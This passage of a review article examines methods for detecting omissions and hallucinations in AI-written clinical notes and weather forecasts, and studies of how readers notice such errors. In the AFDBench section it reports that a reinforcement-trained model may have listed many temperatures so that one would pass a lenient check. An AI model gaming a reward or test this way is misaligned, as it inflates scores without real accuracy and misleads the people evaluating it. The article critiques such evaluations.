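2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
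3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of the clean notes. It flagged 39.7 per cent of the notes that were missing a critical fact.

The team also got a similar procedure to work in a single prompt. The prompt-rewriting software had earlier produced an instruction to list the transcript's facts and then check them, but that prompt performed poorly because the judge could not reason before answering. When allowed to reason first, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10. Flagging every note with a lower score caught 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 58.9 per cent of those missing a critical fact, but also flagged 6.2 per cent of clean notes. The single prompt cost about 5 cents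 per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

Both methods are a clear improvement, but they still miss most omissions.

A further experiment, on 151 pairs, separated the effect of giving a judge a list of facts from the effect of having it check each fact individually. Paired discrimination on omissions was 0.57 for an ordinary judge, 0.63 for a judge that received the list but still gave one overall score, and 0.79 for a judge that gave a separate verdict on each listed fact. Giving the ordinary judge more room to reason raised discrimination only to 0.67.

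The way a system combines the verdicts also matters. It can compute the share of facts that the note covers, but one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes that share. Clean notes covered 95.3 per cent of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, a threshold on this share caught 7.6 per cent of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6 per cent, using the same verdicts.

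Neither method reliably detected a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the doctor's conclusion referred to. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The pipeline's coverage score was also poor at detecting additions, with a paired discrimination of 0.66, so a hospital would need a separate check for hallucinations.

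These rates call for caution mainly because the errors were planted, with exactly one in each faulty note, whereas real notes can have several. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52 per cent of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22 per cent of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85 and 44 per cent. After the team reset the threshold, the single prompt caught 32 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, while the best ordinary judge caught 30 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The improvement on real notes was therefore mainly fewer false alarms.

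The result may also be circular, because the team built the test notes from lists of facts and then found that a judge with a list of facts did best. However, a simpler fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and its own fact lists, scored 0.80 on the same 151 pairs, which counts against this explanation. No outside clinician has reviewed the judges' decisions. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which verdict was whose.

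### Learning importance from clinicians

The rule about critical facts works only if the grades are right. When two language models graded the same details for Fox and colleagues without written criteria, they agreed barely more often than by chance, with a kappa of 0.18. A different pair of models, using detailed criteria on a larger set, reached 0.66. But agreement between models does not make the grades correct. The physician author regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and at first considered only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician accepted six as critical.

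*OmitEHR* estimates the importance of information in a patient's record from what clinicians included in past summaries, instead of from written criteria. Its developers at Stanford University collected the records of 5,000 hospital stays, each with a clinician's summary. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records by whether the summary for that stay reflected its content, and a smaller network learned to predict these labels. To check a new summary, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's record by predicted importance, and a language model looks for the content of the top 100 in the summary. The system reports any sentences whose content the model doesn't find as possible omissions.

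Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, they saw ten flagged by OmitEHR and ten flagged by a similar system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance directly. They did not know which system had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |
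| Top-ranked item confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |

OmitEHR's advantage came from the items further down its list. A reviewer with time for only one item per summary would have done about as well with either system. When the clinicians rejected one of OmitEHR's items, it was usually because the item was unimportant, so predicting importance remained the main difficulty.

The review measured only precision. Nobody read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences, to count the omissions that OmitEHR missed. It probably missed many, because the language model checked only the top 100 sentences, which included only about half of those labelled as reflected in the clinician's summary.

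GPT-5-mini's labels were also imperfect. Their agreement with two clinicians' labels gave kappas of 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians. On 300 sentences that the clinicians had labelled, OmitEHR ranked a sentence reflected in the summary higher than one that was not 82 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5-mini, a difference that was not statistically significant. OmitEHR's better scores on the much larger test set may therefore partly reflect its training on the same kind of machine-made labels. The clinicians' review does not depend on those labels, so it is better evidence for the method, although it covered only 25 patients at one hospital.

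### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method of Karkehabadi and colleagues, does not estimate importance. Somebody has to choose a fact, and the method then tests whether the summary depends on it. It changes the fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes:

change = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | altered source)

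Here L is the average log probability that a language model gives to the summary's tokens. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission.

In one example, a speaker at a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes this to two thirds, one half and one third in turn, and averages the results. A summary with "nearly three quarters" should become much less probable because it conflicts with the altered source, while one with "a large share" should be affected less. The method ranked the two summaries correctly with all four language models tested.

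Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that contained a chosen fact and one that omitted it. They measured how often a randomly chosen summary that omitted its fact got a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary that contained its fact. Guessing would give 0.5. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with the four models, compared with 0.64 for an entailment model that checked whether each fact followed from the summary.

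Changing the wrong fact reduced the results to between 0.53 and 0.55, which shows that the method responds to the chosen fact and not just to any change in the source. But it also responds to wording. When the researchers rephrased the fact without changing its meaning, the summary's probability often changed too. After they subtracted this effect, the results fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, no better than the entailment model. (The adjusted results omit four pairs that had no usable paraphrase.)

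With one replacement per fact, the method worked better for quantities (0.89) than for the reasons behind decisions (0.72). It failed to distinguish a summary with "two years" from one with "several years". It also requires access to the model's token probabilities. The test used only 80 pairs, and 12 of them had construction faults, though removing those made little difference to the results.

### Which methods suit a weather table

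None of these studies tested the methods on weather tables, but all three could be adapted. Checking facts one by one is the easiest to transfer. A clinical system first has to extract the facts from a conversation, while the Galician table already lists them in 96 cells. The agency would therefore skip extraction, which models do much less well than judging. A template can turn each cell into a statement for the judge, as Dušek and Kasner's entailment detector does for restaurant data.

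The table does not show which cells matter, so the agency would have to grade them by importance. It could start by requiring a forecast to mention every storm and every snowfall. The clinical results suggest applying this rule directly rather than averaging over all the cells, because one missing storm would lower the average by only about 1 per cent.

The checks should also include the place, which the Galician detector ignores when it looks for omissions. A judge that has to verify "There will be a storm in Deza at night" is more likely to notice that a forecast mentions storms only in other places.

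MeteoGalicia could also learn from its forecasters which information is important, as OmitEHR does from clinicians. The collection of 3,033 tables and descriptions shows which values forecasters mentioned and which they left out. A network trained on these choices would learn to ignore many of the omissions that the meteorologist accepted, such as a small area of high cloud. Only about 255 of the tables contain a storm, so the network would have much less evidence about dangerous weather, and a fixed rule is safer for rare hazards.

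COVERAGE-TRACE would be simple to run on a table. A program could change "storm" to "clear" in one zone and measure how much less probable the forecast became. Each cell has only 20 permitted values, so no one would need to write the replacements. But forecasts describe groups of cells. "Showers across the region" would remain nearly as probable if one of 32 zones became dry, even though the sentence covers that zone. The program would have to change all the showers at once, which would not show whether the forecast had omitted a particular zone.

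An agency could compare these methods by deliberately introducing omissions, as Fox and colleagues did. It would delete the storm from forecasts that mention one, then count how many of the altered forecasts each method flags. Running the methods on the unaltered forecasts would give the false-alarm rate. The published tests of the Galician detector include neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for omissions.

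## Weather reports written by large language models

Several times a day, local offices of the US National Weather Service publish Area Forecast Discussions, in which forecasters explain what weather they expect and why. The archive is public and holds more than a million texts, so researchers use it to train and test language models. Most tests score a generated discussion by how closely it resembles the forecaster's, and such scores can miss serious errors.

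### Inputs that hold only part of the forecast

*SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) pairs 1,367,041 discussions from 117 stations with maps from the Global Forecast System, an American computer model of the atmosphere. Each map shows temperature, wind and the pressure pattern over North America, with a yellow box around the area the discussion covers. The maps average the forecast over the next two days, so a language model can't infer from them when a front will arrive.

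AFDBench, the smaller collection by Singh and colleagues, supplies numbers instead of maps, but only for one place at one time. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model maps of current conditions around 31 American cities and asked for a report on the next four days. The model has to predict the weather as well as describe it, so a false sentence may come from a bad forecast rather than a misreading of the input.

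In all three collections, the forecasters had information that the model's input does not contain. Higgins and colleagues reduced this mismatch by filtering the discussions. They removed sentences about other weather models, cut everything after the first mention of a day more than two days ahead, and kept only sentences with words such as "trough", "ridge" or "cold front". Singh and colleagues kept the full discussions. One discussion from Des Moines covers Saturday to the following Friday, although its input describes a single moment. Training on such pairs can teach a model to add unsupported content, as happened with ClimateGPT.

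An example that Singh and colleagues present as a success may show this effect. The input for Louisville, Kentucky, gave a temperature of 68.2°F and a south-westerly wind. The model's reasoning included a prediction that a low in the Ozarks would approach, and its report then described a "very weak, moisture-starved boundary" across the area. Readings from one place at one moment cannot show a distant low or the position of a boundary. The forecaster's discussion contained the same phrase, without the comma. Louisville was not one of the two offices that the researchers held back for testing, so the model may have memorised the phrase in training.

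### A ridge described as a trough

A ridge is an elongated area of high pressure, which usually brings settled weather, and a trough is an elongated area of low pressure, which often brings clouds and rain. Confusing the two can reverse a forecast while changing only one word. "A ridge will build over the Southeast on Monday" and "A trough will build over the Southeast on Monday" share eight of their nine words. "High pressure settles across South Carolina early next week" could describe the same weather as the first sentence but shares no words with it. If the first sentence is the correct reference, a score based on word overlap would be higher for the false trough forecast than for the paraphrase.

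Higgins and colleagues therefore designed SPACE (Synoptic Phenomena Alignment and Coverage Evaluation), which compares the weather systems in two texts and the places where each text puts them. For pressure, it works in three steps:

1. A program finds every "high pressure", "low pressure", "ridge" and "trough" in the generated text and in the forecaster's. It treats a ridge as high pressure and a trough as low pressure.
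2. It links each term to the places named later in the same sentence, and groups the systems whose places are the same or related. A three-level tree of place names tells it, for instance, that Colorado and the Rockies are related.
3. It matches a group in one text with a group in the other if they share at least one system of the same kind in a related place.

The score is then

match score = 1 − | L₁/(L₁ + H₁) − L₂/(L₂ + H₂) |

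coverage = matched systems in both texts / all systems in both texts

SPACE = match score × coverage

where L₁ and H₁ are the numbers of matched lows and highs in the generated text, and L₂ and H₂ are those in the forecaster's.

*Supporting information for "SynopticBench"* (2026) gives a worked example from Cleveland. The forecaster expected low pressure followed by high pressure, but the model mentioned only the low. Coverage was 1 because all the systems were in the same general area. The match score was 0.67 because a third of the forecaster's systems were highs and the generated text had none. SPACE was therefore 0.67.

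In a case from Columbia, South Carolina, the forecaster described a ridge over the south-eastern United States, but the model's discussion described a trough and scored 0 on SPACE. The model's discussion for Tucson, Arizona, correctly described high pressure and scored 1. The usual text scores did not clearly separate the two discussions.

The Columbia text also forecast an inch of snow, which the model could not have inferred from the map. SPACE did not penalise this because it checks one kind of phenomenon at a time. The prompt may have contributed to the error because, as printed, it describes the map's shading as precipitation, while the paper describes it as temperature.

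A generated text can also describe the pressure correctly but still predict the wrong weather. The generated discussion for Memphis correctly mentioned high pressure and scored 0.5, but it predicted warm temperatures when the forecaster expected them to be below normal.

### Old forecasts as competitors

Higgins and colleagues included a climatology baseline to test whether the models were using the maps at all. For each test case, it uses a random past discussion from the same station and month, which is fluent and suits the season but has no connection with the day's weather. Another baseline was Llama 3.2 with the map removed.

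| System | ROUGE-L | Language-model judge | SPACE, one station | SPACE, all stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, no map | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
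| Climatology | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The last column pools the discussions for all 117 stations to test whether a model can interpret the weather over the whole country. No model beat climatology on this test. When Higgins and colleagues applied SPACE to temperature (mainly warm and cold fronts), several models beat climatology. *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (UVA Research News, 2026) therefore reports that no model "consistently" beat climatology over the whole area.

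The pooled score makes the baseline hard to beat. At least one of the 117 texts will probably mention any given weather system, and coverage was above 0.92 for every model. The remaining differences come mostly from the balance between highs and lows, which is likely to be about right in old discussions from the same month.

At single stations, the fine-tuned models clearly beat climatology, although Higgins and colleagues had also used the single-station SPACE score to decide when to stop training them. Llama without a map scored higher than the ordinary Llama given the map. Its match score was 0.50, as expected from guessing between high and low pressure, but its coverage was 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the version with the map. A system can therefore raise its SPACE score by naming pressure systems near the station, even without any information about that day's weather.

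Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model in the test, had the lowest ROUGE-L score but the highest score from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is an older model from the same company and may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro's style. On SPACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as climatology. No meteorologist rated the texts, so the study can't show which score is closest to expert opinion.

### Numbers that a model can invent for free

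Singh and colleagues also set out to measure hallucination, but in numbers. Their main accuracy score, Met-Align, extracts the two- and three-digit numbers from both texts:

Met-Align = 100 × (different numbers found in both texts) / (different numbers in the forecaster's text)

They interpret 0 per cent as complete numerical hallucination, but the formula measures the share of the forecaster's different numbers that appear in the generated text. The Des Moines forecaster expected winds of 15 to 25 mph, gusts of 30 to 40 mph and highs from near 40 to near 50 degrees, which gives five different numbers. A generated text that mentions only the winds scores 2/5, or 40 per cent. It still scores 40 per cent if it adds invented gusts of 90 mph and an invented high of 75 degrees. A text with a high of 15 and gusts of 25 also scores 40 per cent, because both numbers appear in the forecast, although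 as wind speeds. A text with no numbers scores 0 without having hallucinated any.

Met-Align is a form of recall because it divides by the count of numbers in the forecaster's text, so it does not penalize invented values. Dividing by the count of numbers in the generated text would give precision.

Input-Grounding, the score meant to show whether a text uses its data, is the average of three checks:

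- **Temperature:** 1 point if any number in the text is within 3°F of the input temperature, or 0.5 if one is within 10°F.
- **Wind:** whether the correct wind direction appears.
- **Pressure:** whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure.

The phrase "gusts of 67 mph" would pass the temperature check for the Louisville input of 68.2°F. A discussion with one correct temperature and nine wrong ones would also pass. The score does not account for rain, snow or storms.

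Style-Align works like Met-Align, but with 11 technical words such as "trough" and "advection" in place of numbers.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four discussions for each input, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On 1,033 discussions from Boston and Morristown, Tennessee, the two offices left out of training, Input-Grounding rose from 0.881 to 0.940 and Style-Align from 0.318 to 0.619. Met-Align stayed at about 14 per cent, which they attribute to the input covering only a single moment.

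The training program rewarded nearly the same things that the final scores measured. It gave points for a temperature within 3°F of the input, the right wind direction, the right pressure pattern and forecasters' vocabulary. The improvement therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy these checks, but it is weaker evidence that the model hallucinated less.

The temperature reward was at its maximum from the first step of training, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to list many temperatures so that one would be close. They consider this unlikely because the Input-Grounding score was also high for the two unseen offices. But that score includes the same lenient check, so a model that listed many temperatures would score well on it too.

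All the models tested had seven or eight billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models now available. The discussions date from January to April, before the peak of the tornado season.

### Telling the model what to discuss

Zheng and colleagues compared claims instead of words or numbers. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to sort the statements in each day's report into fixed categories under eight topics, including temperature, wind, fronts and weather events. "Temperatures rebound" and "increasing temperatures" count as the same claim. They then computed precision and F1 against the claims in the forecaster's report. Human annotators corrected the extracted claims for all 1,292 test reports, and the model's extraction had an F1 of 0.94 against the corrected claims.

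This method penalises added claims as well as missing ones, and allows for different wording. It also ranks systems differently from BLEU. WeatherQA, a model trained on an older weather collection, scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on BLEU (0.19 against 0.09) but lower on claim F1 (0.36 against 0.51).

The prompt lists the topics that the forecaster discussed each day. If the forecaster wrote about fronts and wind on Tuesday, the prompt instructs the model to focus on fronts and wind for that day. This makes reports easier to compare, but it means the model does little of the content selection itself.

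Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained and tested without the list covered an average of 16 per cent of the forecaster's topics. It included pressure systems in 46 per cent of the cases where the forecaster had, but temperature in only 2 per cent. With the list in both training and testing, the average was 94 per cent. A working system would have no forecaster's report from which to take the list, so tests that supply it probably greatly understate how much the system would omit in use.

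The best version of WeatherSyn, with eight billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 0.49 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Gemini scored higher than WeatherSyn on temperature, fronts and events, although they write that their model beats the leading commercial ones on every topic. When experts ranked 144 reports, WeatherSyn and Gemini each came first for factual consistency 29 per cent of the time. The experts corrected rankings made by language models instead of ranking the reports from scratch, which may have influenced them.

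A climatology baseline would have been useful here too. Cold fronts make up 81 per cent of the claims about fronts. If every report made exactly one such claim, a program that always wrote "cold front" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.72 by the usual formula. The best model scored 0.48. Real reports are more complicated, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the best model may do no better than a fixed guess.

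### Evidence written by the same model

These scores all require a forecaster's text, which a newly generated report does not have. *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) instead has the system justify its own report. A program condenses an hourly forecast into six-hour and daily figures. A language model then writes a summary, three to five keywords, warnings if necessary, and a "proof" listing the data patterns behind each keyword.

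For Da Nang in Vietnam, the keywords included "heavy rain" and the system warned of local flooding. The proof was a figure of 130.8 mm of rain on 23 October, which a meteorologist could check against the table in seconds.

The same model writes the report and the proof, and no separate program checks either against the table. For Manila, the keywords included "warm anomaly", although some daily highs were slightly below the seasonal average. Sukhorukov and colleagues call this a local ambiguity. For Da Nang, the summary attributed the rain to "a moist frontal system or tropical disturbance", while the keyword was only "frontal passage". The model is also instructed to cite pressure changes in the proof, but the paper does not list pressure among the hourly input fields, so a model that follows this instruction may have to invent its evidence.

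The proof covers only what the report mentions, so it cannot reveal an omission. Some information may also be lost before the model starts writing. For forecasts of five to ten days, the program leaves out the hourly table. The six-hour and daily figures include rainfall and average wind but not the hourly weather category, so the model's input might include several millimetres of rain without indicating that a thunderstorm would bring it.

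Sukhorukov and colleagues describe forecasts for four cities and do not count errors, so the effect of the proof on accuracy is unknown.

Other researchers let the model query the weather data. *Zephyrus* (2025) found that such agents answered questions about values and locations much better than models without access to the data, but all of them struggled to write full reports. A successor, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train agents for that task. Its prompts leave out the year, which makes it harder for an agent to recall a past event instead of looking up the data.

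### Trials at weather services

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, publishes nearly 300 text products and has tested whether language models could draft some of them. It chose the Shipping Forecast for the trial, which covers 31 sea areas in a rigid format with a fixed vocabulary. The system was a prototype, and the agency has no plans to use AI to produce the forecast.

Steele, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *The promising potential of vision language models*, describe two systems. One received a rule-generated text description of the data, along with 21 worked examples. The other received a one- or two-second video for each sea area, covering the next 24 hours. They fine-tuned the video system on about 1,500 pairs of videos and bulletins from one winter, with some held back for testing.

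They compared each result with the published bulletin word by word.

| Part of the bulletin | Text system, precision (%) | Text system, recall (%) | Video system, precision (%) | Video system, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 78 | 73 | 89 | 44 |
| Visibility | 70 | 80 | 89 | 50 |
| Weather | 40 | 44 | 51 | 38 |
| Wind | 58 | 57 | 53 | 32 |

The average F1 was 62 per cent for the text system and 52 per cent for the video system. The video system's main fault was omission. For visibility, 89 per cent of its words also appeared in the forecaster's bulletin, but it produced only half of the forecaster's words. Both systems did poorly on "weather", a field of at most five words in which forecasters highlight high-impact conditions, and both omitted more than half of the forecasters' words there.

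Exact matching suits this forecast better than ordinary prose, because visibility has only four categories and forecasters cannot choose synonyms freely. Steele and colleagues rejected BERTScore, which gives credit for words with similar meanings, as too lenient. They also considered language-model judges unsuitable for such a specific format. However, their own method treats every word alike, so a wrong wind force counts no more than a wrong timing word.

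The video pairs were divided at random into training and test sets. Neighbouring sea areas often have similar weather, so a test bulletin may closely resemble a training bulletin for the next area. The video system could do worse in a different season.

*Context selection for stylistically controlled weather forecast text generation* (van Dijk, Wolters and Wijnands) describes a system being developed at the Dutch weather service to write drafts for forecasters to review. The system finds past days with similar data and gives the model the forecasts from those days as examples of style. The published results measure how similar the examples are and how well the model predicts forecasters' words, but not how often a draft is wrong.

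Past forecasts can also introduce errors. In one case from the Dutch project, the target forecast was for a dry night with few clouds. The closest past forecast mentioned a chance of fog in the north, and another mentioned rain in the south-east. A model that copied more than the style would add fog or rain to the new report.

According to MetOcean's *Weather forecasts using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2025), the public website Weathermap uses a language model to write forecasts for the next two days at six sites in New Zealand and collects feedback from users. Users can report a storm that was missing from the forecast, but they are less able to tell whether the language model omitted it or the underlying data were wrong.

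### Hail, a misplaced storm and a missing storm

Suppose a generated report mentions hail that is not in the data, puts a storm in the wrong place, or leaves the storm out. The forecaster's text for the same day has the storm in the right place and no hail. These are the errors that each check would detect:

| Check | Invented hail | Storm in the wrong place | Storm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE for pressure | no | only if the text also misplaces the low | only if the text also omits the low |
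| Met-Align | no | no | only through missing numbers, such as gusts |
| Input-Grounding | no | no | no |
| WeatherSyn's claims | yes, if hail has a category | only if the report covers the wrong city or day | yes, but the prompt names the topic |
| AI-Meteorologist's proof | only if a reader checks it | only if a reader checks it | no |
| Met Office word matching | yes | yes, if it is in the wrong sea area | yes |

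SPACE could be adapted to precipitation by replacing high and low pressure with wet and dry weather. It would then detect when a report places a storm in a region where the forecaster expected dry weather. It would still miss an error about hail on a showery day, because hail and showers both count as wet.

Word matching is the strictest and simplest check in the table. It detects all three errors because the Shipping Forecast has a separate entry for each sea area and a small vocabulary. In a free-form discussion, it would also flag every harmless difference in wording. The Galician detector avoids some of these false alarms by looking only for weather values, which it compares with the table instead of with another text.

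That difference matters because, as with PARENT, hail that is absent from the data counts as correct if the forecaster's text also mentions it. Song and colleagues used language-model judges that worked from the data and could have flagged the hail, but these judges did not count omissions.

Official alerts provide another standard for reports of dangerous weather. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tests guidance written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 against real National Weather Service alerts. Its author also developed the system being tested, but has released the cases and the model's responses so that others can check them. An alert establishes in advance that a report should mention the hazard, whatever an individual forecaster wrote. Alerts cannot be used to decide whether a report should mention fog in one valley or light rain in the evening, because most such weather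 never leads to an alert.

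## Reports for readers who cannot check them

A meteorologist can compare a generated forecast with the data, and may notice an error from experience alone. Most people who use forecasts can do neither. They have only the text, and they act on both what it contains and what it leaves out.

### What readers infer from silence

When a forecast does not mention a hurricane, people assume that none is coming. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by the maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A forecast is meant to prepare people for the weather, so they expect it to mention any hurricane.

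Van Deemter describes this inference in a logic of beliefs, adapted from a 2010 paper on lying by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig. A forecast misleads people by withholding information if three conditions hold:

- The forecast does not mention a hurricane.
- People believe that it would have mentioned one if one were coming.
- A hurricane is coming.

The first two conditions lead people to conclude that there will be no hurricane, and the third makes that conclusion false. Misleading people in this way does not require intent, so an automatic system can do it by accident.

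A half-truth is a true statement from which people draw a false conclusion. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, a man boasts of his permanent job without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. A weather report would contain a half-truth if it forecast a dry morning in the north but left out the storms arriving there at noon, and people concluded that the whole day would be dry.

How much people infer from silence depends on what they expect a report to include. Nobody expects a regional forecast to list every patch of high cloud, but everyone expects it to mention storms. Suppose that the data contain a storm on 10 per cent of days, and that human forecasters mention 95 per cent of these storms and never invent one. On a day when the forecast mentions no storm, the probability that the data contain one is

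0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6 per cent

Now suppose that an automatic system replaces the forecasters and mentions only half of the storms. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3 per cent

People who trust the new forecasts as much as they trusted the old ones will underestimate the risk about ninefold, even though every sentence they read may be true. Someone with access to the data could discover the change by comparing a few weeks of forecasts with the tables, but other readers would discover it only when the weather wasn't what they expected.

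### How often people notice an error

Van Deemter argues that fluency makes errors more dangerous, because people take a well-written falsehood more seriously than a badly written one. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured how well people detect errors in fluent text. They did not test badly written versions of the same errors, so their experiment can't show how much the fluency mattered.

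In one study, GPT-3.5 was prompted to answer each of 54 general questions three times, once correctly, once with a small fabrication and once with a large one. For one question, the small fabrication changed "white" to "pale violet hue", and the large one changed it to a neon green that space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. Each of 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

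| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Errors detected, no warning (%) | Errors detected, warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Small fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25 | 32 |
| Large fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48 | 57 |

Nahar and colleagues counted an error as detected if the participant gave one of the two lowest ratings. Random ratings would detect 40 per cent of errors, so participants did worse than chance on the small fabrications. A rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss, so some participants who missed an error may still have had doubts. But the average rating for small fabrications was above 3, so people leaned towards believing them.

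The warning helped a little and did not make people distrust correct answers, but it did not stop them from liking or sharing false ones. Its effect might be larger for people who do not know that a text could be wrong. According to the paper's ethics statement, participants knew that the texts were machine-generated and could contain hallucinations. If they learned this before they began, even the group without the label had been warned.

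Forecast readers may do worse than these participants, who were asked to judge accuracy and could often rely on common sense. Common sense is enough to reject a neon green secret, but readers would need the data to notice that a forecast gives three o'clock for a storm expected at noon.

### Reading with the source alongside

Giving readers the source does not solve the problem if they cannot easily use it. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested this with doctors' notes and GPT-4 summaries of them. Their system divides a summary into short claims and links them to passages in the note. When the reader points at a claim, the system highlights the linked passage. A claim with no basis in the note may have no link, or may link to a passage that contradicts it.

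In one example, the summary mentioned further tests to monitor blood pressure, but the note described the patient's hypertension as stable and recommended no change. A patient who did not know that hypertension means high blood pressure could read both and miss the contradiction.

Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a council of patients and relatives. They answered four questions about summaries with real hallucinations, two with the links and two without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. Participants answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly with links, compared with 12.5 per cent (five out of 40) without them, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. On summaries that experts had checked and corrected, accuracy was 90 per cent with links and 75 per cent without, a difference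 that was not statistically significant.

Participants were about equally confident in their answers with and without links, so those who missed the hallucinations had little sense that anything was wrong. The study was small, and its questions were deliberately tricky. Participants also had a reason to look at the source, which someone glancing at tomorrow's weather may not have.

Highlighting can also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with the supporting facts highlighted. They recognised 84 per cent of the correct answers as correct but only 55 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong, and the highlights tended to make them believe that an answer was accurate. A highlight shows that the model has connected a claim with some part of the input, but the reader still has to check that the input supports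 the claim.

Other systems highlight the words most likely to be wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that people may assume somebody has checked everything left unmarked. Its method estimates how uncertain a model is about each passage. The estimate is lowest when the model would repeat the same false claim every time, so the most consistent hallucinations would go unmarked. *HILL* (2024) reports that marking suspected hallucinations made people more cautious, but its evidence is a 17-person survey about the design and interviews with five users.

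### Simpler notes for patients

Many patients cannot understand their hospital records, so hospitals have a strong reason to simplify them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 discharge notes by doctors at a New York hospital group. The researchers spent six weeks refining the prompt, aiming for one page at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

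The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level fell from eleventh grade to sixth. On a standard scale for patient materials, understandability rose from 13 to 81 per cent. Two doctors on the research team gave the understandability scores, so they are an estimate of what patients would understand.

Twenty-five other doctors then compared the new notes with the originals, and two of them reviewed each note. Of the 100 reviews, 54 gave the highest rating for accuracy, 56 found the note complete, and 18 raised a possible safety concern. In the 46 reviews with a lower accuracy rating, the note's main fault was an omission in 24, a hallucination in four, and something else in the other 18. Of the 43 reviews of notes for patients who had undergone a procedure, 17 found the account of the procedure incomplete.

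One hallucination listed chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, although the original did not mention chest pain. Another note included the statement that the patient had received "water pills for heart problems". This was true, but the patient was only resuming their usual home medicines, and the reviewer thought the wording sounded like a new episode of heart failure. Zaretsky and colleagues classified this error as "other". It fits the definition of a half-truth, and a patient would have had no reason to question it.

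The error counts are uncertain because the doctors often disagreed. The two reviewers of a note agreed on whether it deserved the highest accuracy rating only 48 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give about 50 per cent. The 18 safety concerns could relate to anywhere from nine to 18 notes.

Zaretsky and colleagues attribute many omissions to the emphasis on readability, since short sentences and a one-page limit leave little room to describe a complicated illness. They did not test this by varying the limit. They worry less about omissions than about hallucinations, because patients also receive the original note and can find the missing information there. This safeguard is weak for the patients who most need the simpler version, because they would have to search a long note they find hard to read for something they do not know is missing.

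In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, people who read the simplified letters understood more and had less need of a professional to explain them. But patients can also understand a sentence that is false, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, in a review of such work, distinguishes better comprehensibility from better factual reliability.

### Findings without their limits

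Leaving out a few words can turn a correct statement into a false one. In a clinical trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A language model summarised the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the comparison and the time limit, which made the claim broader than the trial's result.

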